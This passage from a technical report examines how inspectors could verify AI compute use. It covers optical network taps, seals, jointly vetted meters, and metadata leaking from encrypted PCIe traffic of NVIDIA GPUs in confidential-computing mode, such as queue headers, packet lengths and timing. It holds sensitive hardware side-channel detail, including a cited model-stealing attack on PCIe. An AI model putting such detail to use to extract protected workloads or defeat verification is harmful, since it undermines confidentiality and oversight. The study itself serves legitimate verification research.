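The cost of the taps themselves depends mostly on how much traffic they have to handle. Cankaya's main example is a group of 256 Hopper GPUs serving a language model. At full capacity it would send about 0.77 gigabits of responses per second to the outside world, whereas its connections to other groups could carry 204.8 terabits per second, more than 250,000 times as much. Cankaya estimates the following equipment costs, which exclude guards and other physical security:

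| Links | What the taps would record | Share of the data center's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Between the data center and the outside world | All traffic | Below 0.01% |
| Between servers and storage | Fingerprints and times for all traffic | 0.3–0.5% |
| Optical links in the network between GPUs | Random samples | 0.2–1.5% |

Cankaya proposes sampling the network between GPUs with a splitter on every fiber and an optical switch that connects one randomly chosen fiber at a time to a recorder. The splitters always divert the same share of light, so the operator cannot tell from the link which fiber the recorder is reading. An inspector could estimate the total traffic volume from the sampled rates. Recording only metadata would save on processing and storage but not on optical receivers, because even a byte counter has to decode the signal.

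These taps would still miss a lot of communication. Cankaya expects that in most data centers the lowest practical place for them is between two levels of network switches, so they would miss data passing between servers on the same lower-level switch. They would miss more with larger racks because the GPUs in those racks communicate over copper. Cankaya thinks NVIDIA's planned 576-GPU rack could, on its own, train a model comparable to the frontier models of early 2026.

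*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper by Cankaya for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts taps on the ordinary network connections by default and makes taps on the storage and GPU networks optional. For a model that only answers users, the monitored boundary could surround a few hundred chips, since the heavy traffic between them would stay inside. Monitoring training would require either a boundary around the whole training cluster or taps on the faster networks.

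The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues designed for a data center's outside connection covers even less of the network, and they assume that physical monitoring has ruled out every other path. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The gateway rewrites some header fields and releases packets on a fixed schedule so that the operator cannot hide messages in the headers or the timing. An inspector who wanted the original timing of outgoing traffic would have to measure it before the gateway.

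None of these three proposals includes a cost estimate for tapping PCIe. The best-studied taps are therefore on links that don't carry the direct traffic between a CPU and its GPUs.

### Why the operator's counter is a declaration

Suppose an NVSwitch counts 40 terabytes through one port. The driver reads the number, a management program stores it, and another program sends it to the inspector. The operator can change any of these programs, so the inspector could receive a figure of 4 terabytes instead. Even if the switch's counter is accurate, the inspector has received the operator's declaration rather than a measurement.

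Changing the software would not take unusual skill. To study the H100, Gu and colleagues added their own code to NVIDIA's open-source kernel driver and loaded modified libraries to observe the closed parts of the software. An operator could use similar methods to alter a log before anyone else saw it.

A signature from the GPU or switch would help if it covered the traffic count and a nonce from the inspector, but the H100's attestation report covers only firmware and settings. Even if NVIDIA added signed traffic totals, Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features of current AI chips are strong enough to rely on, and fixing a hardware flaw could mean replacing millions of chips.

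Unsigned counters can still be useful if the inspector can compare them with another source. The operator could declare hourly totals for every server, and the inspector could check a random selection with independent meters. The operator must not know in advance which totals the inspector will check. A PCIe interposer is hard to move secretly because someone has to open the server, so it would be better to install interposers permanently and keep secret which hours the inspector will examine.

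### What seals, joint vetting and duplicate instruments change

An independent meter solves the trust problem only if both sides can trust the meter. The inspector needs to know that the operator cannot tamper with it and that it reports the true traffic, and the operator needs to know that it will not leak secrets or damage the server.

Baker and colleagues propose backing up tamper-evident seals on the meters by periodically inspecting a random sample of the sealed devices. If an operator had altered 1% of 10,000 meters, an inspector who opened 300 at random would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one altered meter. If the operator had altered only one meter, the chance of finding it would be 3%.

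Seals cannot show that a device was honest when it arrived, or that all the traffic passes through it. Cankaya's system overview also assumes that a capable state might defeat them, so it adds cameras, sensors and possibly guards from different countries. These measures would be easier to apply at the few cables leaving a building than inside thousands of servers.

Joint vetting covers the device before installation. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides agree on a simple, open design, and that the operator observe the devices' manufacture, scan the finished devices and take some apart. The operator could also keep the devices off the internet and limit how much data they send out. A byte counter suits this approach because it needs far less circuitry than a device that analyzes AI workloads.

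But even a simple chip is hard to verify completely. Cankaya cites research in which a hidden change to a chip's chemical composition altered its behavior without adding any circuits, which made it very hard to find even with an electron microscope. The system overview therefore avoids any chip that both sides have to trust. It relies on duplicate devices and on glass splitters, which both sides can inspect. Cankaya designed the arrangement for cryptographic fingerprints of traffic, but it could also work for byte totals:

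1. A splitter gives the inspector's meter and the operator's meter the same signal.
2. Each meter calculates the total for an agreed interval.
3. The inspector's meter sends out its total. A second splitter gives the operator a copy to compare with its own result.
4. A relay owned by the operator resends the total at a fixed time, which removes any message hidden in the timing or the light.
5. A third splitter returns the relayed total to the inspector's meter, which checks that the relay has not changed it.

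Metadata is harder to report safely than fingerprints. The taps in Cankaya's system send no timestamps, because a dishonest device could hide data in the last digits of a very precise time. An instrument for metadata has to report times and sizes, so the two sides would need to agree on how precise those numbers should be. One rounded total per second would leave little room for hidden messages, but it would also erase any pattern that repeats many times a second, such as the collectives of a model split across GPUs.

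The arrangement also suits fiber better than the copper links inside a server. Cankaya points out that copper cannot be split passively, so two independent meters on one NVLink connection would both need active electronics in or beside the live path. On PCIe, the operator might prefer one jointly vetted interposer per link over two devices from different owners.

If duplicate meters disagree, the inspector knows that something is wrong but not who caused it. A faulty part could produce the same mismatch as deliberate cheating. Cankaya recommends testing the equipment first to learn how often it fails by accident, and agreeing in advance on how to investigate a mismatch. A third meter from a country that both sides accept could help identify the faulty one, if it shared no parts or software with the other two.

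## Reading PCIe traffic that passes through bounce buffers

An observer on the host can read a bounce buffer in memory, and a PCIe analyzer can record the same bytes as they cross the link. Nearly all of these bytes are ciphertext. But the driver and the GPU must also exchange metadata about where each message starts, how much space it takes and whether the receiver has read it, and NVIDIA left some of this metadata unencrypted, at least on Hopper.

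Gu and colleagues examined the traffic of a single H100 in a server with AMD processors, using NVIDIA drivers from the 550 and 570 series. They found six paths between the confidential VM and the GPU. NVIDIA added encryption to each part of its older software instead of building one new channel, so the paths differ in what they protect.

For control calls, one of the six paths, the researchers dumped the shared memory from the hypervisor, as an inspector with access to the host could. For the other paths, they mostly modified NVIDIA's drivers inside the VM and logged what the software did. Those logs show what the drivers placed in shared memory, which the host should be able to read, but they were not recorded from the inspector's position.

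| Path | What it carries | Encrypted | Readable | How the researchers observed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control calls | Requests to the GPU's control processor, and its replies | Body of each message | Headers of the queues and messages | Memory dump from the hypervisor; logs inside the VM |
| Control-processor memory transfers | Small blocks that the driver reads from or writes to GPU memory | The data | Duration, which hints at size | Logs inside the VM |
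| Fault reports | Records of failed memory accesses | The records | A pointer that moves with each new record | Logs inside the VM |
| Unified memory | Commands that manage memory shared by CPU and GPU | Commands sent after setup | Setup commands (signed); their queue pointers and completion signals (unsigned) | Logs inside the VM |
| Memory scrubbing | Commands that erase freed GPU memory | Nothing | Commands (signed); completion signals (unsigned) | Logs inside the VM |
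| CUDA | Model weights, inputs, results and the launching of work | Presumably everything sensitive | Unknown | Logs of keys and encryption calls inside the VM; the rest is closed-source |

### Control calls and their readable headers

A small control processor on the GPU manages the chip's resources. The driver sends it requests, known as control calls, through a command queue in shared memory, and the processor responds through a status queue. Gu and colleagues decoded the calls using a list of 1,588 command types from NVIDIA's software development kit.

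The driver encrypts the body of each call but leaves its header readable. The header contains an authentication tag, a checksum, a sequence number and an element count, which is the number of queue slots that the message fills. Each queue also has a readable header, with a write pointer that marks the slot for the next new message and a read pointer that marks the next message to collect. One of Gu and colleagues' memory dumps, shown in the slides for their talk, contains a queue of 63 slots of 4,096 bytes each and a message with sequence number 2,186 that filled one slot.

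If the sequence number goes up by one with each message, as its name suggests, an inspector could compare two readings taken an hour apart to count the control calls in that hour, without watching the queue in between. The element count gives a rough message length. Gu and colleagues report that, although a call's details are encrypted, an element count above one identifies its type with high accuracy, presumably because few types need more than one slot.

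Many control calls seem to handle setup. *[PATCH 05/10] gpu*, a proposed Linux driver for the same queue, lists messages that allocate a device, a block of memory or a channel, along with events such as a memory fault. A burst of calls might therefore mean that a program has started or stopped, while a model that runs for weeks without interruption might produce few.

The header fields are visible because of how the driver is implemented, and a later driver could encrypt them. A hostile host could also change the pointers to make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder calls.

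### Small transfers and fault reports

To change a small block of the GPU's protected memory, the driver encrypts the new contents, puts them in a shared buffer and sends a control call. The control processor then copies the block across and decrypts it. Reads work in the opposite direction.

The block's size is in the encrypted part of the request, so Gu and colleagues tested whether transfer time revealed it. They logged all 4,394 such transfers in the life of one VM, 453 reads and 3,941 writes. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes took about the same time, because the control call itself took most of that time. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took visibly longer. An observer could therefore distinguish large blocks from small ones, but not 8 bytes from 256.

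The modified driver recorded these times inside the VM. An observer on the host would have to time the gap between request and reply in the two queues, which Gu and colleagues consider possible but did not measure. The observer would also learn little about the workload from the transfers. Even if all 4,394 had been 4,096 bytes long, they would have totaled 18 megabytes, about a thousandth the size of a 16-gigabyte model.

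Fault reports reveal even less. When a program tries to access memory it has no right to use, the GPU records a fault. The control processor encrypts the record and copies it to shared memory, then moves a pointer that the host can read through one of the GPU's registers. Gu and colleagues triggered faults on purpose and traced how the drivers collect the records. An observer could count faults by watching the pointer, but the researchers rate the risk as low because faults are rare.

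They may be less rare in programs that use unified memory, which gives the CPU and GPU one set of addresses and moves data between them on demand. *Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing on GPU-based Systems* (Yang, Sonji and Jog, 2025) explains that when a GPU tries to access data still in the CPU's memory, it triggers a fault, which a driver on the CPU then handles. Such a program could keep the pointer moving constantly. But in the paper's tests on an H100, GPU programs that relied on unified memory in CC mode ran 189 times slower on average, so an operator has good reason to avoid it for a large model.

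### Commands that the driver signs but does not encrypt

Two of the paths depend on SEC2, a security processor inside the GPU. A hostile host can read some of the commands, but because SEC2 checks their signatures, the host cannot change them undetected.

Unified memory uses this processor mainly at startup. The driver sends it signed, readable commands, which contain no secrets, to set up 16 channels for launching work and 16 partner channels for tracking progress. The pointers and completion signals for this exchange are unprotected. Once the 16 pairs are running, the driver encrypts the commands it sends through them, and the GPU keeps their queue pointers in protected memory. An observer could see the system start, but afterward would see only encrypted bundles of commands and encrypted completion signals.

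Memory scrubbing also lets an observer tell when GPU memory is being freed. Before the GPU reuses freed memory, the security processor overwrites it with zeros so that the next user cannot recover the contents. The driver splits a large region into chunks and writes signed, unencrypted commands for each chunk into shared memory. The processor writes a readable signal when it finishes each chunk. A command to erase memory has to specify which part, so an observer who understood the format could probably add up the amount. If 60 gigabytes were freed at once, the operator had probably unloaded a model or ended a job.

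NVIDIA may be preparing to hide the commands. Recent drivers create a separate encryption key for scrubbing but do not use it, and Gu and colleagues suspect it is meant for a later version. The completion signals would be harder to hide, because the security processor has hardware for decryption but none for encryption.

### What the register scan left open

Gu and colleagues scanned the H100's registers in CC mode and found 1,042 fields that still returned a nonzero value, which might also provide some metadata. The other 99.78% of fields returned zero, which could mean that the firewall was hiding a register or that no register existed at that address.

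A few of the readable fields might count traffic. To look for a counter, an inspector could scan the window, ask the operator to copy a known amount of data to the GPU, and scan again. Fields that changed by a matching amount would be candidates. The first scan could not have identified them because it recorded only which fields held a value, not which values changed as the GPU worked.

### Why the CUDA path is the hardest to see

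Most AI programs use a GPU through NVIDIA's CUDA software. The CUDA path carries the traffic that would interest an inspector most, including the model's weights, its inputs and outputs, and the commands that launch kernels (small programs that run on the GPU's arithmetic units). Gu and colleagues could see less of this path than of any other because the relevant parts of CUDA are closed-source.

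The researchers replaced OpenSSL, the encryption library that CUDA calls, with a modified copy that logged each use. CUDA had fetched two sets of keys, one for the GPU's copy engines and one for the security processor. The researchers infer that weights and kernel code travel through the copy engines, while smaller items, such as a kernel's arguments and launch settings, go to the security processor. They describe this as reasoned speculation. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) also describes commands, kernels and data crossing PCIe encrypted through a bounce buffer, but does not distinguish the two routes. In *About CE and SEC2*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user asked how the copy engine and the security processor work, and the reply called them internal parts that NVIDIA does not document further.

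### How a large copy divides into pieces

Asad and Grunseid counted 17,505 decryption calls averaging about 517 kilobytes, which is the best evidence of how CUDA moves large amounts of data. If CUDA splits the data into pieces of up to 512 kibibytes (524 kilobytes), the 8.25 GiB in their test would need exactly 16,896 full pieces. The other 609 calls could be smaller transfers, which would explain why the average is slightly below 524 kilobytes and why the total exceeds 8.25 GiB.

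The test covered copies from the GPU to the CPU. Loading a model sends data from the CPU to the GPU, and the pieces may be a different size in that direction. If they are the same size, 16 gigabytes of weights would cross in about 31,000 pieces (16,000,000,000 ÷ 517,000). At 10 gigabytes per second, the load would take 1.6 seconds, with a new piece about every 52 microseconds.

An inspector who could count pieces but not measure them would have to treat each one as full, and the last piece of every copy usually isn't. The estimate would be too high by half a piece per copy on average:

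- If the 16 gigabytes crossed as a single copy, the error would be at most 517 kilobytes, or 0.003%.
- If they crossed as 1,000 separate copies, one for each block of weights, the error would average about 0.26 gigabytes, or 1.6%.
- A 32-byte copy would look like 517 kilobytes, an overestimate of about 16,000 times.

Counting pieces therefore works well for loading a model but badly for the very small copies a model makes while it runs. A PCIe analyzer would avoid most of the rounding because it can add up the lengths in the packet headers, which stay readable in the bounce-buffer modes.

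Asad and Grunseid's probe ran inside the VM, but a program on the host should be able to watch the same buffers fill. The host program could recognize a new piece even if the VM sent the same data twice, because the changing IV produces different ciphertext each time. The software reuses its buffers, though, so the host program would undercount the pieces unless it checked each buffer before the next piece overwrote it.

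An inspector would also need a custom tool. Linux has a general bounce-buffer system with built-in logging, but Asad and Grunseid found that the log recorded only the VM's disk and network traffic. NVIDIA's driver manages the GPU's buffers separately. The disk traffic could still serve as a rough check. If the GPU receives 16 gigabytes soon after the VM reads 16 gigabytes from its virtual disk, the operator has probably loaded a model from storage.

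### How much the timing of a copy reveals

Asad and Grunseid also measured how fast copies of different sizes crossed PCIe on a B200 in CC mode. The times in the last column are calculated from those speeds.

| Size of copy | Speed (gigabytes per second) | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 KB | 0.13 | 31 microseconds |
| 64 KB | 1.86 | 35 microseconds |
| 256 KB | 4.93 | 53 microseconds |
| 1 MB | 7.21 | 145 microseconds |
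| 16 MB | 9.41 | 1.8 milliseconds |
| 64 MB | 9.64 | 7.0 milliseconds |

For copies of a megabyte or more, the time grows with the size, so an observer could estimate the size from the time. Below 64 kilobytes, fixed overhead hides differences in size. Asad and Grunseid attribute 3 to 6 microseconds of that overhead to preparing the cipher. The H100's control processor showed a similar pattern, taking the same time for everything up to 256 bytes.

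*The Serialized Bridge* reports comparable times for a 32-byte copy, about 40 microseconds on Blackwell and 35 on an H200. It also estimates that setting up a crossing takes about 330 microseconds, but that can't be true of every copy if a whole copy can take 40. The authors inferred the larger figure from a program that allocated new memory before each copy, so it probably includes the allocation time.

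The same study found that copies within one CUDA context, a program's private session with the GPU, do not overlap in CC mode. Sixteen streams of small copies finished no faster than one. This should help an observer, who would see one program's copies one after another instead of mixed together. Copies from different contexts can still overlap.

#### The conflicting speeds for large copies

Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 gigabytes per second for large copies in both directions. Later in the paper, they report 3.5 gigabytes per second for copies from CPU to GPU, compared with 51.6 when CC mode is off. They do not explain why the 3.5 figure is lower than their earlier measurement.

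The cause may be the kind of memory they used. Programs normally get the fastest copies from pinned memory, which the operating system locks in place so that the GPU can fetch from it directly. In *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, Verma and Drean (2026) found that CC mode reversed this advantage on a B300. Copies using pinned memory reached only 4 to 11 gigabytes per second, while those using ordinary memory reached 15. But on an H100, Yang and colleagues measured nearly the same speed for both kinds, at most 3.03 gigabytes per second.

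A single CPU core in the H100 server could encrypt only 3.36 gigabytes per second, which explains most of that server's limit. Asad and Grunseid's CPU could encrypt 13.9 gigabytes per second, so their lower figure is not due to a slow processor, but it could be due to their test program. On one Blackwell server, *The Serialized Bridge* reports about 5 gigabytes per second with one program and 10 with another, each using a single context.

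At 3.5 gigabytes per second, the 16-gigabyte load would take 4.6 seconds instead of 1.6. An inspector who timed the load and assumed the wrong speed would misjudge the model's size by a factor of almost three. The number of pieces would be the same at both speeds, so counting them is a safer way to estimate size than timing the load.

Software can change the loading time far more than this. *The Serialized Bridge* describes loading GPT-OSS-120B, an open model of 59 GiB, onto a B300 in 287 seconds with the standard loader and in 8.4 seconds with an improved loader that used eight contexts at once. With several processes, the total transfer rate on the B300 reached 34 gigabytes per second, so a rate well above 10 gigabytes per second does not prove that CC mode is off.

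The inspector could also calibrate each server by asking the operator to copy a known amount of data in both directions. This would establish the piece size and normal speed for the installed driver. The result would hold only until the next update, and an operator could configure its real workload differently from the test.

Three of these studies come from companies that sell confidential-computing services: Asad and Grunseid's, Verma and Drean's, and *The Serialized Bridge*. The companies have an interest in showing that the slowdown is small or avoidable, but no obvious reason to misstate the size of a buffer. The disagreement over speed therefore more likely comes from different test conditions than from bias.

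### What it costs to launch a kernel

A GPU program spends much of its time launching kernels. Asad and Grunseid found that CC mode on a B200 added about 12 microseconds to each submission of work, but almost no time to the wait for the GPU to finish. When they repeated the test with eight GPUs in one confidential VM, each launch took about 31 microseconds.

Verma and Drean found a similar increase on a B300, from 7.4 to 26 microseconds per launch. The overhead was present with one GPU and about twice as large with several. On their H200 server, CC mode roughly doubled launch time, regardless of the number of GPUs. Yang and colleagues measured a smaller average increase of 42% on the H100, though one of their test programs, which launched only ten kernels, had a fivefold increase.

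Asad and Grunseid use their result to predict how much CC mode slows a language model. They multiply the number of submissions in each step by 12 microseconds. They tested this on vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. Each step took 4.51 milliseconds without CC mode and 6.79 with it. Dividing the extra 2.28 milliseconds by 12 microseconds gives about 190 submissions, close to the 185 or so they expected from the way vLLM splits up its work.

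That rule is not reliable enough for an inspector to work out the number of launches from a slowdown. In Asad and Grunseid's own test program, about 181 separate submissions added 3.7 milliseconds per step, or about 20 microseconds each. *The Serialized Bridge* also offers a different explanation for vLLM's slowdown. In its profile of vLLM on a B300, 1,138 small copies that each needed newly allocated memory accounted for 1.54 of the 1.56 seconds lost. The paper rules out launches as the cause because launching every kernel separately slowed vLLM by the same amount with CC mode on and off.

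The two studies used different models and numbers of users, and both effects could be real. But an inspector who measured only the delay could not tell whether it came from many launches or a few slow copies. The calculation also needs the speed of the same workload with CC mode off, which the inspector would not normally have. To count launches, the inspector would need to see a separate sign of each one in the traffic.

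### Whether an observer can count launches

Asad and Grunseid attribute the extra 12 microseconds to the encrypted channel that carries control calls. If they are right, each launch is a control call with a readable header, and the sequence number would increase with each launch. An observer on the host could then count launches by reading that number at intervals, without decrypting anything. If launches take another route, the sequence number would not increase with them.

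Asad and Grunseid's evidence is a trace of system calls, the requests a program makes to its operating system. The trace showed GPU commands passing through NVIDIA's driver. They do not report whether the number of system calls matched the number of launches, so some or all of the calls could have been for setup. They also cite Gu and colleagues as finding the same structure on the H100.

Gu and colleagues did not establish this. They could not follow a launch through the closed part of CUDA, and they list its protection as unknown. Their observations suggest otherwise. Only NVIDIA's kernel-mode driver, which runs inside the operating system, communicates with the control processor. They modified that driver to log every control call, and report that CUDA contacted the driver mainly to start up, create channels, fetch keys and clean up. Launches stayed within the closed software. The researchers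 suggest that CUDA submits work through the security processor, or through channels like the 16 that serve unified memory.

A list of NVIDIA's hardware interfaces on pkg.go.dev, a documentation site for the Go programming language, includes a Hopper interface whose name refers to launching work through SEC2. The name fits Gu and colleagues' suggestion but does not show that CUDA uses the interface for every launch.

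Yang and colleagues give a third account, based on profiling one launch on an H100. The software made a call to the driver, allocated a bounce buffer, and switched from the VM to the host and back. They attribute most of the delay to these switches. They also found that the first launch of a new kernel takes much longer than later ones. The allocation may therefore have been a one-time step, in which case it would not show how later launches reach the GPU.

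NVIDIA's account of performance on Blackwell says that "secure work submission latency" is often the larger source of overhead when serving models, but it does not describe the route that submitted work takes. Verma and Drean found that most of the delay came from setup before the encryption, and they leave it to NVIDIA to explain the cause.

On the H100, the evidence suggests that kernel launches bypass the control queue. Blackwell could differ, because Asad and Grunseid used a newer chip and driver. To test a particular server, the operator could launch 10,000 kernels one at a time, and the inspector could read the sequence number before and after. A rise of about 10,000 would mean that launches are control calls, while a rise of a few dozen would mean that they are not.

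If launches do bypass the queue, a PCIe analyzer might still detect them. Without CC mode, the driver places commands in a queue and then writes to a "doorbell", a register that alerts the GPU to new work. Both the doorbell write and the GPU's fetch of the commands cross PCIe. If CC mode keeps a similar sequence for CUDA, every launch could produce a small, recognizable burst of packets. Asad and Grunseid measured 15.7 microseconds per submission, so one CPU thread could produce at most about 64,000 bursts a second, slow enough for an analyzer to separate them. But the driver could combine several launches into one fetch, so before using bursts to count launches, the inspector would have to compare them with a known number of launches.

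## Reading PCIe traffic encrypted by IDE

Once TDISP and IDE replace the bounce buffers, a program on the host will no longer have a shared copy of the GPU's traffic to inspect. An instrument on the PCIe link will still receive every packet, and IDE leaves most of each packet's header readable.

*CVM-Store* (October 2026), a paper on storage for confidential VMs, describes TDISP as still not widely available commercially. The evidence for what an inspector could read therefore comes from the PCIe standard and engineers' accounts of it, not from tests on NVIDIA GPUs.

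### What the host loses

*Overcoming Verification Hurdles in IDE and TDISP Systems* (Manocha, 2025) describes how a TDISP connection starts. The host configures the device's interface and asks a trusted security manager on the CPU to lock it. The interface then enters a running state, in which the VM can manage it. If the host later tries to change a protected setting or resets the device, the interface goes into an error state.

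The host could log these events, so it would know when a session began and ended. *TEE Device Interface Secure Protocol (TDISP) for PCIe and CXL* (Solomon, 2023) notes that the host still manages the machine's resources, so it would also know how much memory the VM had. But neither the session times nor the memory size would show how much data the GPU moved.

An inspector could, for example, lose sight of the H100's control queues. Gu and colleagues located them by scanning memory for a page whose first entry was its own address. That page holds a table of 129 addresses, which lead to every slot in both queues. If NVIDIA moved the table and the queues into private memory, the scan would find nothing, and the inspector could no longer read the sequence numbers and element counts. The 517-kilobyte pieces that Asad and Grunseid counted would probably disappear too, because the software would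 no longer have to fit the data into a buffer.

On some AMD processors, the host might still notice when the GPU wrote to private memory. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's confidential VMs, these processors encrypt memory so that the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. A host that could read the ciphertext could check a page repeatedly and see when it changed. But newer AMD processors can hide the ciphertext from the host, and a VM can refuse to start without this feature. The CPU's attestation report shows whether the feature and AMD's version of TDISP are active.

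### One packet, field by field

PCIe devices communicate in transaction layer packets (TLPs). According to *Hermes Attack* (2020), which describes how to steal AI models by recording unprotected PCIe traffic, a write takes one packet, containing a header and the data. A read takes two packets, a request with only a header and a "completion" that returns the data. Headers with 64-bit addresses are 16 bytes long.

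IDE adds a prefix before the header and an authentication tag after the data. It encrypts the data, but its original form leaves the whole header unencrypted. *Compute Express Link (CXL) Link-level Integrity and Data Encryption (CXL IDE)* (Makaram and Harriman, 2021) confirms this for CXL, a related standard that follows the PCIe rules for ordinary device traffic. The patent *Stream routing and ide enhancements for PCIe* (2025) describes the same arrangement for PCIe and lists the individual fields.

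| Field | What it contains | Protection under IDE |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Kind of packet, such as a memory read, memory write or completion | Authenticated but readable |
| Length | Amount of data, in units of four bytes | Authenticated but readable |
| Requester identifier | Bus position of the device that made the request | Authenticated but readable |
| Request number (the standard's "Tag" field) | A number that matches a completion to its request | Authenticated but readable |
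| Address | Memory location to read or write | Authenticated; readable unless partial header encryption hides the lower bits |
| Byte enables | Which bytes to use in the first and last four-byte units | Authenticated; readable unless partial header encryption is on |
| IDE prefix | Stream identifier, a packet counter and four one-bit flags | Authenticated but readable |
| Payload | The data | Encrypted and authenticated |
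| Plaintext checksum (optional) | A check for errors in the encryption hardware | Encrypted and authenticated |
| Authentication tag | A 96-bit code with which the receiver detects changes | Readable; IDE generates it |
| Sequence number, local prefixes, link checksum | Information for delivery across a single link | Outside IDE, readable |

The type and length fields are the most useful for measuring volume. The requester identifier helps separate bulk data from commands. Requests from a GPU copy engine fetching model weights from the VM's memory carry the GPU's identifier, while CPU writes to a GPU register, for example to signal new work, carry an identifier from the CPU's side. Intel's *PCIe TLP ID Generation* explains that the requester identifier and the request number together identify a transaction, so an observer could also match each read to its completion and time the reply.

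*Introducing PCIe's Integrity and Data Encryption Feature (IDE)* (Goncalves, 2023) explains that the receiver recognizes an encrypted packet by its prefix. One flag in the prefix marks packets that come from a trusted environment such as a confidential VM. A device in the running state accepts only flagged packets for its protected memory, so an inspector could use the flag to distinguish the VM's traffic from the host's requests to the same GPU. Another flag shows which of two sets of keys the sender used. It changes when the two ends refresh their keys, which is unrelated to the workload.

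The counter in the prefix counts posted requests (those that need no reply, such as memory writes). Receivers use it to detect missing or reordered packets. An inspector might compare it with the instrument's own count to check whether the instrument had missed any writes. The newer packet format of PCIe 6.0 carries the same information in a header extension instead of the prefix, so the instrument would have to handle both formats.

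Authentication protects only the two ends of the link, because the inspector has no key to check the tag. A readable header therefore does not prove to the inspector that the packet came from the GPU.

Existing PCIe analyzers can probably read these fields. *Get ready for PCI Express* (2022), a webinar by the analyzer maker Teledyne LeCroy, covered the layout of the prefix and the use of keys to decrypt the payload, so an operator could keep the payload unreadable by withholding the keys.

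### What a switch between the CPU and the GPU can read

Many servers have a PCIe switch between the CPU and the GPUs. What the switch can read depends on which of two kinds of encrypted connection, or stream, the server uses.

A link stream covers all packets that cross the link between two directly connected ports. If there is a switch between the CPU and the GPU, the link on each side of it needs its own stream. The switch has to decrypt every packet it receives and encrypt it again before sending it on, so it can read everything, including model weights. Makaram and Harriman therefore list the switch among the components a user has to trust.

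A selective stream runs all the way from the CPU's port to the GPU's. A switch between them forwards the stream's packets unchanged and, as Solomon notes, can at best copy the ciphertext. The switch still has to read each header to route the packet, so it has access to the same metadata as an instrument on the link.

TDISP generally uses selective streams, though it allows link streams for devices that connect directly to the CPU. With selective streams, an operator could let an inspector examine or even replace a PCIe switch without revealing a model. The switch's byte counters would also keep working, but if the operator's software reported the counts, they would still be only the operator's declaration.

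Selective streams may not cover all the traffic on a link. The rules quoted in the patent assign a memory request to a stream mainly by its destination address, and a completion to the same stream as its request. Packets outside the chosen address ranges can cross the link unencrypted unless the operator has set up a default stream for them. An instrument should therefore discard the payload of every packet, because IDE may not have encrypted it.

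Goncalves writes that a port can have up to 8 link streams and 256 selective streams. The stream identifier is a number, and the host's software decides which connection it refers to. The inspector could independently find the identifier for a GPU's connection by asking the operator to copy a known amount of data to that GPU and seeing which identifier appeared on the packets.

A selective stream can also connect two devices below the same switch, such as a GPU and a network card. Their packets would never reach the CPU, so an instrument between the switch and the CPU would miss them, but one on the GPU's own link would record them. NVIDIA's current confidential modes do not support such direct transfers, though TDISP might make them possible if the VM admitted both devices.

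### Adding up a transfer

Suppose the GPU writes 1 MiB (1,048,576 bytes) of results into the VM's memory, and the server allows 256 bytes of data per packet. The transfer needs 1,048,576 ÷ 256 = 4,096 packets. Each packet's length field, which counts in units of four bytes, is 64. The observer adds up the fields and gets 4,096 × 64 × 4 = 1,048,576 bytes, the exact size of the transfer.

The number of packets depends on the server's settings. With 512 bytes per packet, the same transfer would take 2,048 packets, but each length field would be 128 and the sum of the lengths would not change. An inspector should therefore add up the lengths rather than count packets.

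Transfers in the other direction are easier to miscount. To load a model, the GPU sends read requests to the VM's memory and receives the data in completions. A read request also has a length field, which gives the amount of data requested. If the GPU requested 1 MiB in 2,048 reads of 512 bytes each, the CPU might reply with 4,096 completions of 256 bytes. An instrument that added up every length field would get 2 MiB, so it has to use the type field to count only the packets that carry data.

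A simpler meter that counted all the bytes on the wire would overestimate the size of the transfer. The 16-byte header and 12-byte authentication tag on each of the 4,096 packets add 114,688 bytes, or about 11%, and the prefixes and link-level fields add more.

This overhead can vary because IDE lets several packets share one authentication tag, which is called aggregation. Soni (2021), in *Verification of Integrity and Data Encryption(IDE) for PCIe Devices*, explains that only the last packet in the group carries the tag. If the GPU grouped its packets in eights, the 1 MiB transfer would need 512 tags instead of 4,096, taking up 6,144 bytes instead of 49,152.

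Each packet in an aggregated group keeps its own header and length, so the length fields still add up to 1 MiB. All the packets in a group must belong to the same stream and the same broad class: posted requests, requests that need a reply, or completions. Packets from outside the group may travel between them, so the end of a group does not mark the end of a copy.

The instrument would have to process a 256-byte packet about every five nanoseconds if IDE came close to the 51.6 gigabytes per second that Asad and Grunseid measured with CC mode off. At that speed, a 16-gigabyte model would load as 62.5 million packets in about 0.3 seconds. Saving only their headers would take a gigabyte, so it would be better to keep running totals.

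### How partial header encryption hides addresses

Even when the data is encrypted, the addresses can reveal something about what a program is doing. For example, an observer might notice that the GPU reads the same region of memory every hour, or that the CPU keeps writing to the same register. PCIe 6.0 added partial header encryption to limit this kind of inference.

*Partial Header Encryption in Integrity and Data Encryption for PCIe* (Chhabriya, 2024) lists four settings, each of which hides a different number of address bits. Bit 0 is the lowest bit. An observer who cannot read any of the lowest 18 bits knows the location only to within 2¹⁸ bytes, or 256 KiB. The other values are calculated the same way.

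| Address bits hidden | How closely an observer can locate an access |
|---|---|
| None (feature off) | Within 4 bytes, or exactly with the byte enables |
| 17 to 2 | Within 256 KiB |
| 25 to 2 | Within 64 MiB |
| 33 to 2 | Within 16 GiB |
| 41 to 2 | Within 4 TiB |

The two lowest bits are not on the list because PCIe addresses memory in four-byte units. The byte enables specify which bytes in the first and last units the request applies to. All four settings encrypt them too, except in a few special requests such as atomic operations. A packet carrying 101 bytes needs a length field of at least 26, or 104 bytes, and an observer who can't see the byte enables cannot tell that three of those bytes are unused. The error is at most six bytes per packet, so it matters only for very small transfers.

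All four settings leave the type, length, requester identifier and stream identifier readable, so the length fields of the 1 MiB transfer add up to the same total under each setting.

However, the observer would find it harder to tell where one copy ended and the next began. When addresses are readable, a run of packets to neighboring locations probably belongs to a single copy. At the weakest setting, the 1 MiB write would appear as about 1,024 packets to each of four neighboring 256 KiB blocks. At the strongest, all 4,096 packets would probably appear to go to the same place, so the observer would have to look for pauses between copies instead.

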